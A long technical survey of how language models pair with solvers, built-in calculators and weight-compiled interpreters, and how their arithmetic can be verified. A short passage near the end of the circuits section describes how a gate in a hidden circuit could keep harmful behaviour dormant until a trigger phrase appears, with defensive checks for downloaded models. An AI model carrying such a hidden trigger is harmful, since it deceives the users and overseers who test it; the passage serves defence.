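Models can also lean towards one answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. To separate solving from guessing, the evaluation required models to give a satisfying assignment with every "satisfiable" answer. A bias towards "satisfiable" would be especially harmful in entailment tests, because a model that rarely answers "unsat" will miss conclusions that follow from the premises.

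None of these tests gave a leading reasoning model the same problems with and without a solver, so it is unclear how much solvers help current models. On small puzzles the gain may well be close to zero. But a solver can still return a proof with its "unsat", whereas a careful reader has to check a model's written argument.

Contracts show the opposite trade-off. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with a solver at judging whether a statement follows from a contract clause. The models were more accurate because they used assumptions that the clause doesn't contain. The solver often answered "neutral" because the formulas lacked those assumptions, as with Harry. Asking the models to write the assumptions down didn't fix this, because they left some out and made others up. Someone who wants the most likely reading may prefer the language model, while a lawyer looking for gaps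 in a contract might prefer the solver.

### Building the constraints piece by piece

The 2023 systems mostly had the model write a complete translation in one go. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) describes a system that lets the model build the constraints gradually. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. The model can add, replace or delete a constraint, view the current list, clear it, or run the solver. Szeider found these six tools more reliable than an earlier, longer list.

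After each edit, the software checks the new item's syntax and, depending on the solver, looks for type errors or other common mistakes. If the item fails, the list stays unchanged and the model receives the error message. In one session, a user asked for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals and supplied the distances. The model wrote the constraints, including one requiring the tour to visit each city once, and the solver returned a route of 1,564 km and confirmed that no shorter one exists.

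The solver stops at a set time limit, and 30 seconds was enough in Szeider's tests. It reports "sat", "unsat", "timeout" or "error", so a model can distinguish a problem with no solution from one that took too long.

A second language model can then review the result, seeing only the original problem, the constraints and the answer. If the answer is "sat", it checks the solver's example against every condition in the text. If the answer is "unsat", it checks that every constraint comes from the text, because an invented constraint can make a solvable problem unsolvable, while a missing one can't. With Dana's reversed rule, the reviewer would only have to notice that an untrained person holds a badge, which is easier than finding the mistake in the formula. But the reviewer may also make mistakes, and Szeider tried the system on sample problems without measuring its accuracy.

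Szeider's *CP-Agent* (2025) replaces the special tools with general Python execution and a prompt of fewer than 50 lines. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved all 101 problems in a constraint benchmark, while the best fixed workflow solved about 70%. In one puzzle, the 20-digit numbers were too large for the solver, so the model rewrote the problem with a variable for each carry, as in long addition by hand. Before the test, Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 reference solutions. Real users' questions don't usually get this clean-up, and if the 70% comes from the original version of the benchmark, the clean-up also explains part of the gap.

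### Correct form, wrong meaning

Error messages can help a model fix malformed formulas. Logic-LM gives the model the error message, the faulty formulas, and examples of common mistakes, and asks it to try again. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows the usual practice of measuring separately how many translations run and how many of those give the right answer. Logic-LM's repairs mainly improved the first measure. On FOLIO, they raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. He and Wang saw something similar when they let GPT-4o retry after syntax errors. With up to ten attempts instead of one, its Prolog score rose from 49% to 71% on GSM-Hard, the arithmetic test with large numbers, but stayed at 43% on zebra puzzles.

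Grammar-constrained generation prevents malformed formulas instead of repairing them. Before the model produces each token, the runtime uses a grammar, a definition of well-formed formulas, to exclude every token that couldn't continue a valid formula. The model therefore can't leave a parenthesis open or stop halfway through a rule. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes another error, in which a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another and the solver treats them as unrelated. The grammar can prevent this too if it includes a fixed list of names.

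But the grammar would accept both versions of Dana's second rule, since they contain the same symbols in a different order. It would also accept a formula with a dropped "for all" or an invented premise. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, concludes that checking form helps models of all kinds, while checking meaning is a different and harder problem. (The same problem affects theorem statements and software specifications.)

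Some methods do check the meaning of a translation. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules to generate the admissible logical readings of an English sentence, then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. Dana's reversed rule should fail this test. The method returns "abstain" when it can't decide, and it covers only the kinds of sentence its rules support.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English, translate that English into a new formula, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They applied this method to two Texas legal codes. A mismatch is a good sign that something went wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that the original formula is correct. If the model reversed Dana's rule in the first formula and then translated that formula back and forth perfectly, the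 two formulas would match and both would be wrong.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a solver pipeline that checks whether a chatbot's answers agree with a company's written policies. The service, called Automated Reasoning checks, became generally available in August 2025. In the account by An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, it works like this:

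1. Before the chatbot goes into use, a language model translates the policy into variables and rules in SMT-LIB. Staff can read the rules in structured English, test them and correct them.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim, using the policy's variables.
3. A solver compares the translations. By default all three must agree in meaning, or the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.
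4. The solver then tests the claim against the policy. The claim is valid if it follows, invalid if it contradicts the policy and premises, and satisfiable if it is compatible with them but doesn't follow. If the premises themselves contradict the policy, the verdict is "impossible".

One example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits for 60 cents each, which are worth a dollar towards up to half the fee, but the senior discount then falls to 25%. A 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that she can't. The visit costs $35.75 without credits but about $35.34 with 15 credits. The solver found both cases and returned "satisfiable", while two Claude models from 2025 wrongly judged the chatbot's answer valid. The correct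 answer is yes, because she can choose to buy credits, but the solver didn't reach it because the formalization treated her choice as an unknown fact.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each three times, for 1,689 decisions. The answer was valid in 1,131 of them. Nobody had corrected the automatic translations of the policies. "Soundness" here means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, and recall is the share of valid answers that the system approved.

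| Method | Approved | Wrongly approved | Soundness (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 99.4 | 14.9 |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 344 | 27 | 98.4 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 97.1 | 55.0 |
| Logic-LM | 243 | 33 | 98.0 | 18.6 |
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 99.9 | 6.6 |

The 99.4% is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every request, including those the system declined to approve. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report recall for that reason. Of the 179 answers that Amazon's system approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for Claude acting as judge, a difference that is probably too small to mean much. Amazon's system also failed to approve 85% of the valid answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available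 in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, but in this test the system classified only 42.4% of cases correctly.

*Position* (2026) argues that a learned judge is only ever probably right, so a symbolic checker should make the final decision. The argument is good when the input is already formal, such as a completed puzzle grid. In Amazon's system, the translation into logic is also only probably right, so the verdict is too. The solver's advantage there is that it outputs the rules behind each verdict, which a person can check.

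Correcting the policy by hand helps. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of work raised the number of valid answers that the system approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong approvals from two to none. About a third of the test questions played no part in the corrections. Contradictions helped locate errors. The document said that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions elsewhere, such as denied boarding. The automatic translation missed the exceptions, so the rules clashed, and the solver returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules. This check wouldn't catch Dana's reversed rule, because that rule contradicts nothing.

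The chatbot can revise a rejected answer using the solver's feedback instead of sending it to a person. With hand-corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid verdicts from 9% to 46%. But Amazon's own system judged the revisions, and each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. The translation step adds about 5 to 15 seconds per answer. A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The system might approve this if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

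Acar and Goldweber (2026), also at Amazon, suggest in *Safe Autoformalization* that a translation need not be perfect if it is known to be stricter or looser than the intended rule. Anything that satisfies a stricter formula also satisfies the rule, so the formula is safe to enforce. A looser formula follows from the rule, so it is safe to use as a known fact. Their method generates many candidate formulas, has a solver order them by strength, and looks for the best stricter formula and the best looser one. They proved the method correct in Lean, but for ordinary English a language model decides whether a candidate is stricter or looser, and the guarantee depends on that model not accepting a false comparison.

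### Where solvers stop

Solvers may run out of time. A formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and clever search can avoid trying most of them, but not in every case. Whether any method could solve every SAT problem in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

In practice, solving time often depends heavily on how the constraints are written. Szeider notes that one extra constraint can cut it from days to seconds. Language models can suggest such constraints. For a problem about arranging golfers into weekly groups, one suggestion let a solver finish in three minutes on cases it hadn't solved in ten hours. These constraints sometimes exclude valid solutions, so if the solver finds no solution with one added, the original problem may still have one. Szeider's system therefore runs the solver on the original problem at the same time.

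For some kinds of problem, no solver can always give an answer. Given enough time, a solver can decide any constraints that only add and compare whole numbers, but mathematicians proved in 1970 that no procedure can decide every case once constraints can also multiply unknown whole numbers together. In first-order logic, a good prover eventually finds a proof if the conclusion follows but may search forever if it doesn't. AWS warns that its service may time out on exponents or irrational numbers. A pipeline therefore has to report "unknown" separately from "doesn't follow", because running out of time doesn't settle the question.

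Other problems have no exact rules to translate. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples from company policies, and Szeider points out that almost nobody could write constraints that define a fair timetable. A company could replace "as soon as possible" with "within four hours", and a solver could then check exactly whether each reply met that limit. But someone at the company would still have to decide whether four hours is soon enough.

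## Can exact computation be built into the network itself?

Interpreters and solvers are separate software that does the exact computation, while the network only writes the request and reads the result. Some researchers would rather have the network do all of it, so that a model could multiply 74,829 × 6,153 correctly without pausing or running code. They have tried replacing exact rules with differentiable approximations so that a network can be trained through them, attaching a ready-made calculator to a language model, and calculating the weights directly instead of training them.

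### Rules that a network can learn through

Training uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Exact rules rarely have a useful gradient. A carry, for example, is either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally flips it.

DeepProbLog, the 2018 system that feeds neural predictions into a logic program, avoids this problem by applying exact rules to uncertain facts. Suppose it has to learn to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labeled only with their sum. For one pair, the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that produce each sum, so a sum of 8 gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a sum of 9 gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the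 correct sum is 9, training raises the 0.18, which makes the network more confident that the images show a 3 and a 6. The addition is exact, so any wrong sum comes from a misread digit.

The drawback is that the number of possible readings grows quickly, from 100 for two single digits to ten billion for two five-digit numbers. DeepProbLog can often avoid going through them one by one, but not always. Scallop, a later system, can keep only the few most probable readings, which is much faster but makes the probabilities approximate.

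Other systems replace exact logical rules with arithmetic on degrees of truth. A common method represents truth as a number between 0 and 1 and computes "A and B" as the product of their two values. If a trained network assigns 0.99 to each of 100 true facts, a conclusion that depends on all of them gets a value of about 0.37, although it is true in ordinary logic.

Neural Arithmetic Logic Units, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2018, have the same problem with numbers. Their design pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, so that a unit learns to subtract, ignore or add each input. A unit multiplies by adding logarithms. But the formula for the weights never quite reaches 1. If two weights stop at 0.9999, the unit computes 74,829 + 6,153 as about 80,973.9 instead of 80,982, and its result for 74,829 × 6,153 is more than 900,000 too low.

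The obvious remedy is to round the network after training. Differentiable logic gate networks, which *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) mentions as a precedent, train with continuous approximations of logic gates and then replace each one with an ordinary gate. The finished network is a deterministic circuit, but training may not have found the right circuit for the task.

### Calculators attached to a language model

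If people already know how to multiply exactly, the network doesn't have to learn it. OccamLLM, from 2024, uses a language model's internal vectors to set up a small symbolic network that performs the operation, and a learned switch determines which of the two supplies the next token. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, put an actual calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their module has 17 million parameters, sits just after one of the first layers and leaves the model's own weights alone. It works like this:

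1. The module does nothing until the user's question is complete.
2. An attention mechanism then finds the numbers and the operation in the question. For each digit position, it outputs a probability for each possible digit.
3. The calculator takes the most probable digit in each position and the most probable operation, and computes the result with ordinary operations on the graphics chip.
4. A learned gate for each later token controls how much of the result enters the model's vectors. The gates can stay near zero when a question needs no arithmetic.

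The model then writes the answer without any intermediate tokens. On the BIG-bench arithmetic test, with numbers of up to five digits, it scored 98% to 99%, including on multiplication. An add-on of the same size, trained on the same data but without a calculator, did far worse.

Since the calculator is exact, the remaining errors must come from the learned parts around it, which read the question and write out the result. Dietz and Klakow trace the model's slightly weaker results on division to a difference in distribution between the test numbers and the training data. The module also had serious trouble until they aligned its numbers from the left to match Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which groups digits from the left, up to three per token.

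The calculator also blocks the gradient, because choosing the most probable digit is a discontinuous operation. Dietz and Klakow therefore had to train the reading part separately, with labels that gave the correct numbers and operation for every example. They also tried a bypass around the calculator that let the gradient through, but that version was less accurate. Labels are easy to produce for "What is 324 times 87332?" but much harder for word problems, for which Dietz and Klakow suggest a procedure like Toolformer's. The module removes the pause for a tool, but the model still has to learn what to calculate.

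### Programs as weights

Another option is to skip training and choose the weights so that the network carries out a known program. RASP (2021) is a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do, and Tracr (2023) compiles each RASP program into the weights of its own small transformer.

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed one transformer that can run any program. The input contains both the program and the memory, the network carries out one instruction per run, and its output becomes the next input. It needs only one kind of instruction, which subtracts the number in cell A from the number in cell B, stores the result in B, and jumps to instruction C if the result is zero or less. To add 3 to 5, for example, the program subtracts 3 from a cell containing 0, which leaves −3, and then subtracts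 −3 from 5.

The network can use attention to find the memory cell it needs at each step. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each other position by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The higher this score, the more that position contributes to the result. Giannou and colleagues write each address in binary with −1 in place of 0, so address 5, or 101, becomes (+1, −1, +1). Its score against itself is 3, and its score against any other three-bit address is at most 1. Attention normally blends all the positions to some degree, but if the weights magnify the scores enough, the contribution from the wrong cells becomes arbitrarily small.

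### Percepta's interpreter

In March 2026, the AI company Percepta built a WebAssembly interpreter into the weights of a transformer. WebAssembly is a simple instruction set into which compilers can translate languages such as C. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a network with seven layers, each with 18 attention heads whose keys and queries contain only two numbers each.

The network receives a program as tokens and writes out every step of its execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. To add 3 and 5, it writes 3, 5 and 8, then tokens that output the 8 and halt. It also writes notes on how the stack of stored values changes. This resembles chain of thought, except that the weights fix every step.

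A transformer can't go back and overwrite its text, so reading memory becomes a search. To read cell 5, the network must find the most recent step that stored something there. Suppose that a step that writes to cell i leaves the key (2i, −i²), and a step that needs cell q uses the query (q, 1). The score is then

2qi − i² = q² − (q − i)².

Since (q − i)² is never negative, the score is highest when i = q. These are the scores near cell 5 for q = 5:

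| Cell i | Key (2i, −i²) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (6, −9) | 21 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 24 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 25 |
| 6 | (12, −36) | 24 |
| 7 | (14, −49) | 21 |

A single number per key wouldn't work, because the score would be a linear function of that number, and the key with the largest or smallest number would always score highest. With two numbers, the keys lie on a curve, and any key can score highest for a suitable query. Tzamos prints the key with +i², which must be a slip, because the highest cell number would then always score highest.

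The curve also makes the search fast. Going from cell i to cell i + 1 changes the score by 2q − 2i − 1, which is positive when i is below q and negative from q onwards, so the scores rise up to cell q and fall after it. Comparing two neighbours in the middle of the list shows which half contains cell q, and repeating this finds one cell among a million in about 20 comparisons. Percepta's software keeps the keys in a geometric structure that allows this kind of search while the text grows. Over a million tokens, the structured search needs about 20 million comparisons per head, while ordinary attention needs about 500 billion because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

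The method depends on reading only the highest-scoring cell. Ordinary attention weights cells by the exponentials of their scores, so when the correct cell scores 25 and its neighbours score 24, the correct cell gets only about 56% of the weight. Percepta therefore uses a "hard-max", which gives all the weight to the highest score. Several writes to the same cell would tie, so the keys also need a term that favours the latest write, such as a tiny bonus that grows with each step. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number beyond about 16.8 million (4,096 squared), so in memories with far more than 4,096 cells, the difference of 1 between neighbouring scores could be lost to rounding.

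Tzamos reports generating more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and solving a Sudoku known to be difficult in under three minutes. At that speed, three minutes is roughly five million tokens, and so at most about five million instructions, which a normal computer executes in a few milliseconds. The network's vectors have only 36 numbers each, and it cannot process natural language, so something else would have to turn a question into a program. Tzamos suggests pairing such a network with a larger, more general model. He also says that the transformer's execution is correct whenever the compiled program is, which follows from the construction if the weights and arithmetic behave as designed.

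*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) returned to the looped design and fitted 22 kinds of instruction into eight layers, whereas Giannou and colleagues had needed ten layers for one kind. Its memory has a fixed size, so each step takes the same amount of computation however long the program runs. After every instruction, the last layer corrects small drifts in stored values by resetting them to exactly +1 or −1. Loom runs programs compiled from a subset of C, including a Sudoku solver and a Snake game. Numbers in the default version have only eight bits, so a program would have to break 74,829 × 6,153 into smaller operations.

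### Adding a circuit to a finished language model

To be useful in conversation, an exact circuit has to share a network with a language model without disturbing the model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds arithmetic to two open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. Sah lengthened the models' internal vectors, from 2,560 numbers to 3,700 in Granite and from 2,560 to 5,115 in Qwen, and the circuit computes in the new part. The models already use all of the original numbers. When Sah cleared some of them in Granite to make room for the circuit, the arithmetic mostly worked, but the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

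The extra length also disrupts normalization. Before each step, these models divide a vector by its root mean square, a kind of average size. The 1,140 added numbers are mostly zero, so they reduce the root mean square to about √(2560/3700) ≈ 0.83 of its original value, which would make all the original numbers about 20% too large. Sah cancels this by multiplying the normalization weights for the original part by 0.83. Without this correction, Qwen's score on a set of school science questions fell by 54 points.

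The same division rescales the circuit's numbers by a factor that can vary 250-fold from token to token. Sah stores a 1 next to each value x, so if the model multiplies both by an unknown factor λ, the circuit can recover λx / λ = x. Networks of this kind can't do this division directly, so a bank of units with exponentially spaced scales approximates it closely enough to recover the right whole number.

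In Granite, the first 11 layers find the numbers and check that the text is a problem the circuit can handle. The next 19 do the arithmetic, and the last 10 write the answer. Sah compared the modified models with the unmodified ones and with models he fine-tuned on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on additions, subtractions and multiplications with numbers of one to six digits.

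| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | With circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 24.7 | 42.2 | 96.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 73.7 | 61.7 | 99.7 |

Sah's headline figures are slightly higher, 99.17% for Granite and 100% for Qwen on 1,200 problems, because they count only the digits that the circuit writes. The language model then continues the text and sometimes makes the answer wrong. For −7 × −32,270, Qwen's circuit correctly wrote 225890 and the language model added another 0. When the whole number in the text is counted, the scores on the same problems are 97.08% and 99.50%. Fine-tuning is also a weak baseline here. The small networks of Qiu and colleagues, which were trained on perhaps 25 times as many examples, learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly.

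Granite also made real calculation errors. It gave −348 × 29 as −9,082 instead of −10,092 because it stores numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are half a unit apart between 64 and 128. The circuit determines a carry by comparing a column total with a threshold such as 39.5, and a rounding error of about half a unit can make that comparison come out wrong. Switching only the circuit to 32-bit numbers fixed all five multiplication errors that Sah traced to rounding. An experimental division circuit was even more sensitive to rounding, solving all 10,000 test problems in 32-bit arithmetic but 56.1% in bfloat16.

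The circuit handles a narrow range of problems. It multiplies two numbers only if they have at most seven digits in total, so for 74,829 × 6,153, which has nine, it would stay off and the language model would answer alone. It also stays off for decimals, chains of operations and amounts with a dollar sign. These restrictions kept the circuit from interfering with other text, and it stayed off in all 10,400 passages that Sah used to check for false alarms. But users aren't told when the language model is answering alone.

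Widening the models in the simplest way raised Granite's memory use from 6.8 to 13.6 GiB and Qwen's from 7.9 to 19.1 GiB. Sah cut these figures to 7.9 and 10.7 GiB by storing only the circuit's nonzero weights. Even then, Granite took 36% longer to process a 2,048-token prompt and Qwen 49% longer, whether or not the prompt contained any arithmetic.

### Circuits written by an AI agent

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code, design the circuits. The agent could examine the weights of small models and add attention heads and other units to existing layers, but it couldn't use gradient training. Each added component has a gate that is exactly zero unless the expected prompt appears. For multiplication, the agent could test the model on numbers of up to six digits. The resulting circuits got every test problem right at the lengths the original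 models couldn't handle, up to 20 digits, while models fine-tuned on 25,600 practice examples got at most 2.1% of those problems right. The agent had help from a manual describing a multiplication design that had worked in earlier sessions.

The addition circuits also made no errors on their test, which gave each circuit 3,000 random sums of up to 30 digits. But each circuit looks for carries only within a limited number of columns, and a carry can travel further than that. It passes straight through any column whose digits add up to 9, as in the six middle columns of 99,999,999 + 10,000,001. According to the agent's own reports, a run of five to eight such columns can make the circuits fail. In random numbers, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so 3,000 sums would probably not include a run of even five. Such runs are far more common in real data, because people like round numbers and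 prices that end in 99. A perfect score on random sums is therefore weak evidence that the circuits handle these cases, whereas Mohsenvand's Sketchpad comes with a check of every possible step.

The circuits also depend on the hardware and the wording of the question. Three of the five multiplication circuits for one model solved an example on the data-centre chip but had no effect on the same example on a laptop's graphics chip. The circuits rely on a fixed form of question, such as "What is a × b?" with an instruction to reply with only the number.

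### Whole processors inside a language model

A general processor would not need a new circuit for each task. Chawla and Dhiman describe Qwenputer, which adds a simple processor to Qwen 3.5 4B as extra layers, and QwenPU, an extension of it. QwenPU can run a tiny story-writing model as a program, but the large model has to process about 25,000 tokens for every character of the story.

For their own system, LM², Chawla and Dhiman trained a different story-writing model whose calculations fit directly into the large model's layers. It needs one token per character. The story model's units output only 0 or 1, depending on whether a whole number z reaches a threshold θ, and the large model can compute this exactly as max(0, z − θ + 1) − max(0, z − θ). With θ = 10, for example, z = 9 gives 0 − 0 = 0 and z = 14 gives 5 − 4 = 1. The sums have to stay small because bfloat16 represents every whole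 number exactly only up to 256. These restrictions made the story model worse at predicting text. It scored 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for the one that QwenPU runs (lower is better). The combined file is 18.1 GB, while the large model alone would need less than 2 GB. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that they haven't shown any advantage over running the story model separately.

### Is it better than calling a tool?

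Sah gives three reasons for putting computation in the weights. The model is a single file that works where no other software may run. It doesn't have to pause mid-sentence to call a tool, which is awkward for a server that handles many requests at once. And nobody has to let a model run arbitrary code on their computer. Dietz and Klakow add that a language model could learn to use a built-in calculator from the start of its training, as one step in solving larger problems, although they haven't tried this. Tzamos thinks that a model that relies on tools can't really compute, just as building aeroplanes doesn't mean humans can fly. He also likes that his network writes out every step, while a tool returns only its answer.

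The last two points from Tzamos matter more for understanding networks than for getting the right answer, and an interpreter can print its intermediate steps too. The security argument is a good reason to avoid a general interpreter but a weak reason to avoid a calculator. The pause adds a real delay, especially if the server has to process the text again afterwards, but only when the model calls the tool, whereas Sah's circuit slows down every token.

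Sah himself says calling Python is straightforward, and in his tests an external Python program got every problem right without adding any weights. Python also handles 1,000-digit numbers and division, and a programmer can fix a faulty tool without changing the model. For now, an external tool seems clearly better wherever the software can call one. Built-in circuits make more sense for a model on a device that can't run other programs, or for research into what networks can do.

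Exact arithmetic also doesn't help much if a model can't work out what to calculate. Sah's circuit raised scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, only from 73.2% to 74.2% for Granite and from 75.6% to 76.4% for Qwen. On GSM-Hard, the version with large numbers, Rivadeneira Quintero estimated that correcting every sum and difference in a small Qwen model's written working would raise its score from 23.5% to 28.25% at best. Correcting products and quotients as well would raise it to 32.0% at best. Codex, a larger and very different model, gained far more on this test by writing whole programs.

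Hidden circuits also create a new risk. The gate that keeps Sah's circuit switched off on ordinary text could also hide harmful behavior until a particular phrase appears, and he warns that ordinary tests can't reliably detect this. He recommends that people who download a model compare the sizes of its internal vectors with the published design, look for blocks of weights with no connection to the rest, and check the file's hash against the original.

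## Can a neural model's arithmetic be guaranteed on every input?

Rivadeneira Quintero's addition circuits got a perfect score on random sums, but that doesn't rule out errors on other sums. More random tests wouldn't rule them out either, because there are infinitely many sums and any test covers only some of them. A guarantee needs a finite set of facts about the network from which every answer follows.

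Adding by hand suggests how to guarantee a network's addition on every input. A person adding two long numbers on paper works on one column at a time, with two digits and perhaps a carry in each. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible columns, however long the numbers are. So if a network reads only one column at a time, writes each result to an external memory and retains nothing else, 200 tests cover sums of any length. Mohsenvand, who traces the idea to E. F. Moore's 1956 work on simple machines, applies it to a small pretrained language model in a system called Sketchpad.

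### How Sketchpad works

The outside memory is a sheet, a grid whose cells each hold a digit or are empty. The model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also accepts images. Mohsenvand kept the model's weights fixed and trained an adapter, a set of extra weights about 1.2% of the model's size.

For each step, the runtime gives the model the name of an operation and a picture of three cells. In a single pass the model outputs up to three tokens, usually a digit, a carry and the next operation. The runtime writes the digit and carry on the sheet and moves on to the next three cells. The model never receives the rest of the sheet or its own earlier outputs.

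A view is one operation together with one possible filling of the three cells. There are 2,446 of them:

| Operation | Contents of the cells | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Add a column | carry and two digits | 242 |
| Multiply two digits | one digit of each factor, and a carry | 1,100 |
| Add to the running total | carry, product digit, digit of the total | 440 |
| Write out a last carry, or fetch the next digit of the multiplier | the carry or the digit | 13 |
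| Subtract a column | borrow and two digits | 242 |
| Estimate a digit of a quotient | two digits of the remainder, one of the divisor | 400 |
| Lower an estimate by 1 | the estimate | 9 |

(Adding a column has 242 views instead of 200 because either digit can also be blank, which makes 2 × 11 × 11.)

Mohsenvand trained the adapter on these same views. The test is valid despite this overlap, which would normally invalidate it, because it covers every input the model will ever receive. The model therefore doesn't need to generalize. Without the adapter, Qwen got 12 of the 2,446 right.

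Computing 74,829 × 6,153 takes 56 steps, 14 for each digit of 6,153. Suppose the model has multiplied by the 3, the 5 and the 1, for a running total of 11,448,837, and is now multiplying by the 6. It has just computed 6 × 2 + 5 = 17, so it carries 1, and the next digit of 74,829 is 8.

1. The runtime shows the model 8, 6 and 1 and the operation "multiply". Since 8 × 6 + 1 = 49, the model outputs 9, a carry of 4, and "add" as the next operation.
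2. The runtime writes these down and shows the model the carry from the previous addition (1), the new 9, and the matching digit of the running total (4). Since 1 + 9 + 4 = 14, the model outputs 4, a carry of 1, and "multiply".
3. The runtime writes the 4 into the total and moves one column to the left, where the model will multiply 4 by 6 and add the carry of 4.

That 4 is the fourth digit of the final answer, 460,422,837.

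Division is harder to squeeze into three cells, because each digit of the quotient depends on the whole divisor. Mohsenvand uses a method from Donald Knuth's textbook on algorithms. If the divisor starts with a digit d of at least 5, and the remainder starts with r₁ and r₂, the estimate

min(9, ⌊(10r₁ + r₂) / d⌋)

is never too low and at most 2 too high (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). When d is smaller than 5, the model first multiplies both numbers by the same small factor. In 4,100 ÷ 59, the estimate for the first digit is ⌊41 / 5⌋ = 8. But 8 × 59 is 472, more than 410, so the subtraction ends with a borrow in the leading column and the model lowers the estimate to 7. As 7 × 59 = 413 is still too much, it goes down to 6.

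### From 2,446 checks to every length

Let c be the state of the sheet after t steps, view(c) what the runtime shows the model next, f(v) the model's output for a view v, and T(v) the correct output. Each step then turns the sheet into

c′ = paint(c, f(view(c))),

where "paint" stands for the runtime's writing and moving. Mohsenvand's Theorem 1 is that if f(v) = T(v) for every view that a correct calculation can reach, the model's calculation is correct at every step, whatever its length. The proof is by induction. The model's sheet and the correct sheet start out the same. If they are the same after t steps, the runtime shows the same view, the model gives the correct output, and they are still the same after t + 1 steps. The converse also holds as long as different outputs leave different sheets, so the check demands nothing unnecessary.

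All this depends on f having no input except v. In chain of thought, the model also reads its earlier steps, so the same column can appear in infinitely many contexts. Theorem 2 shows that testing then can't provide a guarantee. For any finite set of tests, Mohsenvand can construct a small network that passes them all but fails on some longer input.

The construction is simple. The network looks up the correct answer, whose logit (the score from which the model computes a token's probability) leads by some amount R. But one attention head also adds

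4Rk / (eᶜ + n)

to the logit of a wrong answer, where n is the number of tokens after the first, k is how many of them are input symbols, and c is now a constant that the designer picks. Suppose eᶜ = 35. At step 16 the head adds 72/73 of R, which isn't quite enough to change the answer, and at step 17 it adds 76/75 of R, which is. A larger constant postpones the failure for as long as one likes.

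No list of correct answers can prove that GPT-6.1 Sol won't fail beyond some length, though this doesn't mean it must fail. A proof would have to use something about the weights. Mohsenvand gives one sufficient condition: the earlier text never shifts any logit by as much as half the smallest lead. That looks very hard to establish for a large model with a long context.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. It proves that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and return an input length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on every input. The paper also constructs a faulty binary adder that reproduces every step of the correct procedure on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

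Fixing the input length makes the number of tests finite but not necessarily manageable. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many examples a tester needs to confirm that a circuit computes the right function, when the tester knows only its approximate size. With one extra gate, a circuit can detect a particular pattern in t of its input bits and give wrong answers only on inputs with that pattern. There are 2ᵗ patterns, and each example can rule out at most one of these faulty circuits, so the tester needs at least 2ᵗ examples, or more than four billion for t = 32. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also prove a similar result for transformers with one extra attention head. In their experiments, some transformers that had passed extensive checks on binary addition still made errors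 on a larger test, and different transformers often failed on different inputs.

Sketchpad avoids this because its 2,446 views are all the possible inputs to a step. It requires no assumptions about the network's size or internal workings.

### Rounding and the 3.02 margin

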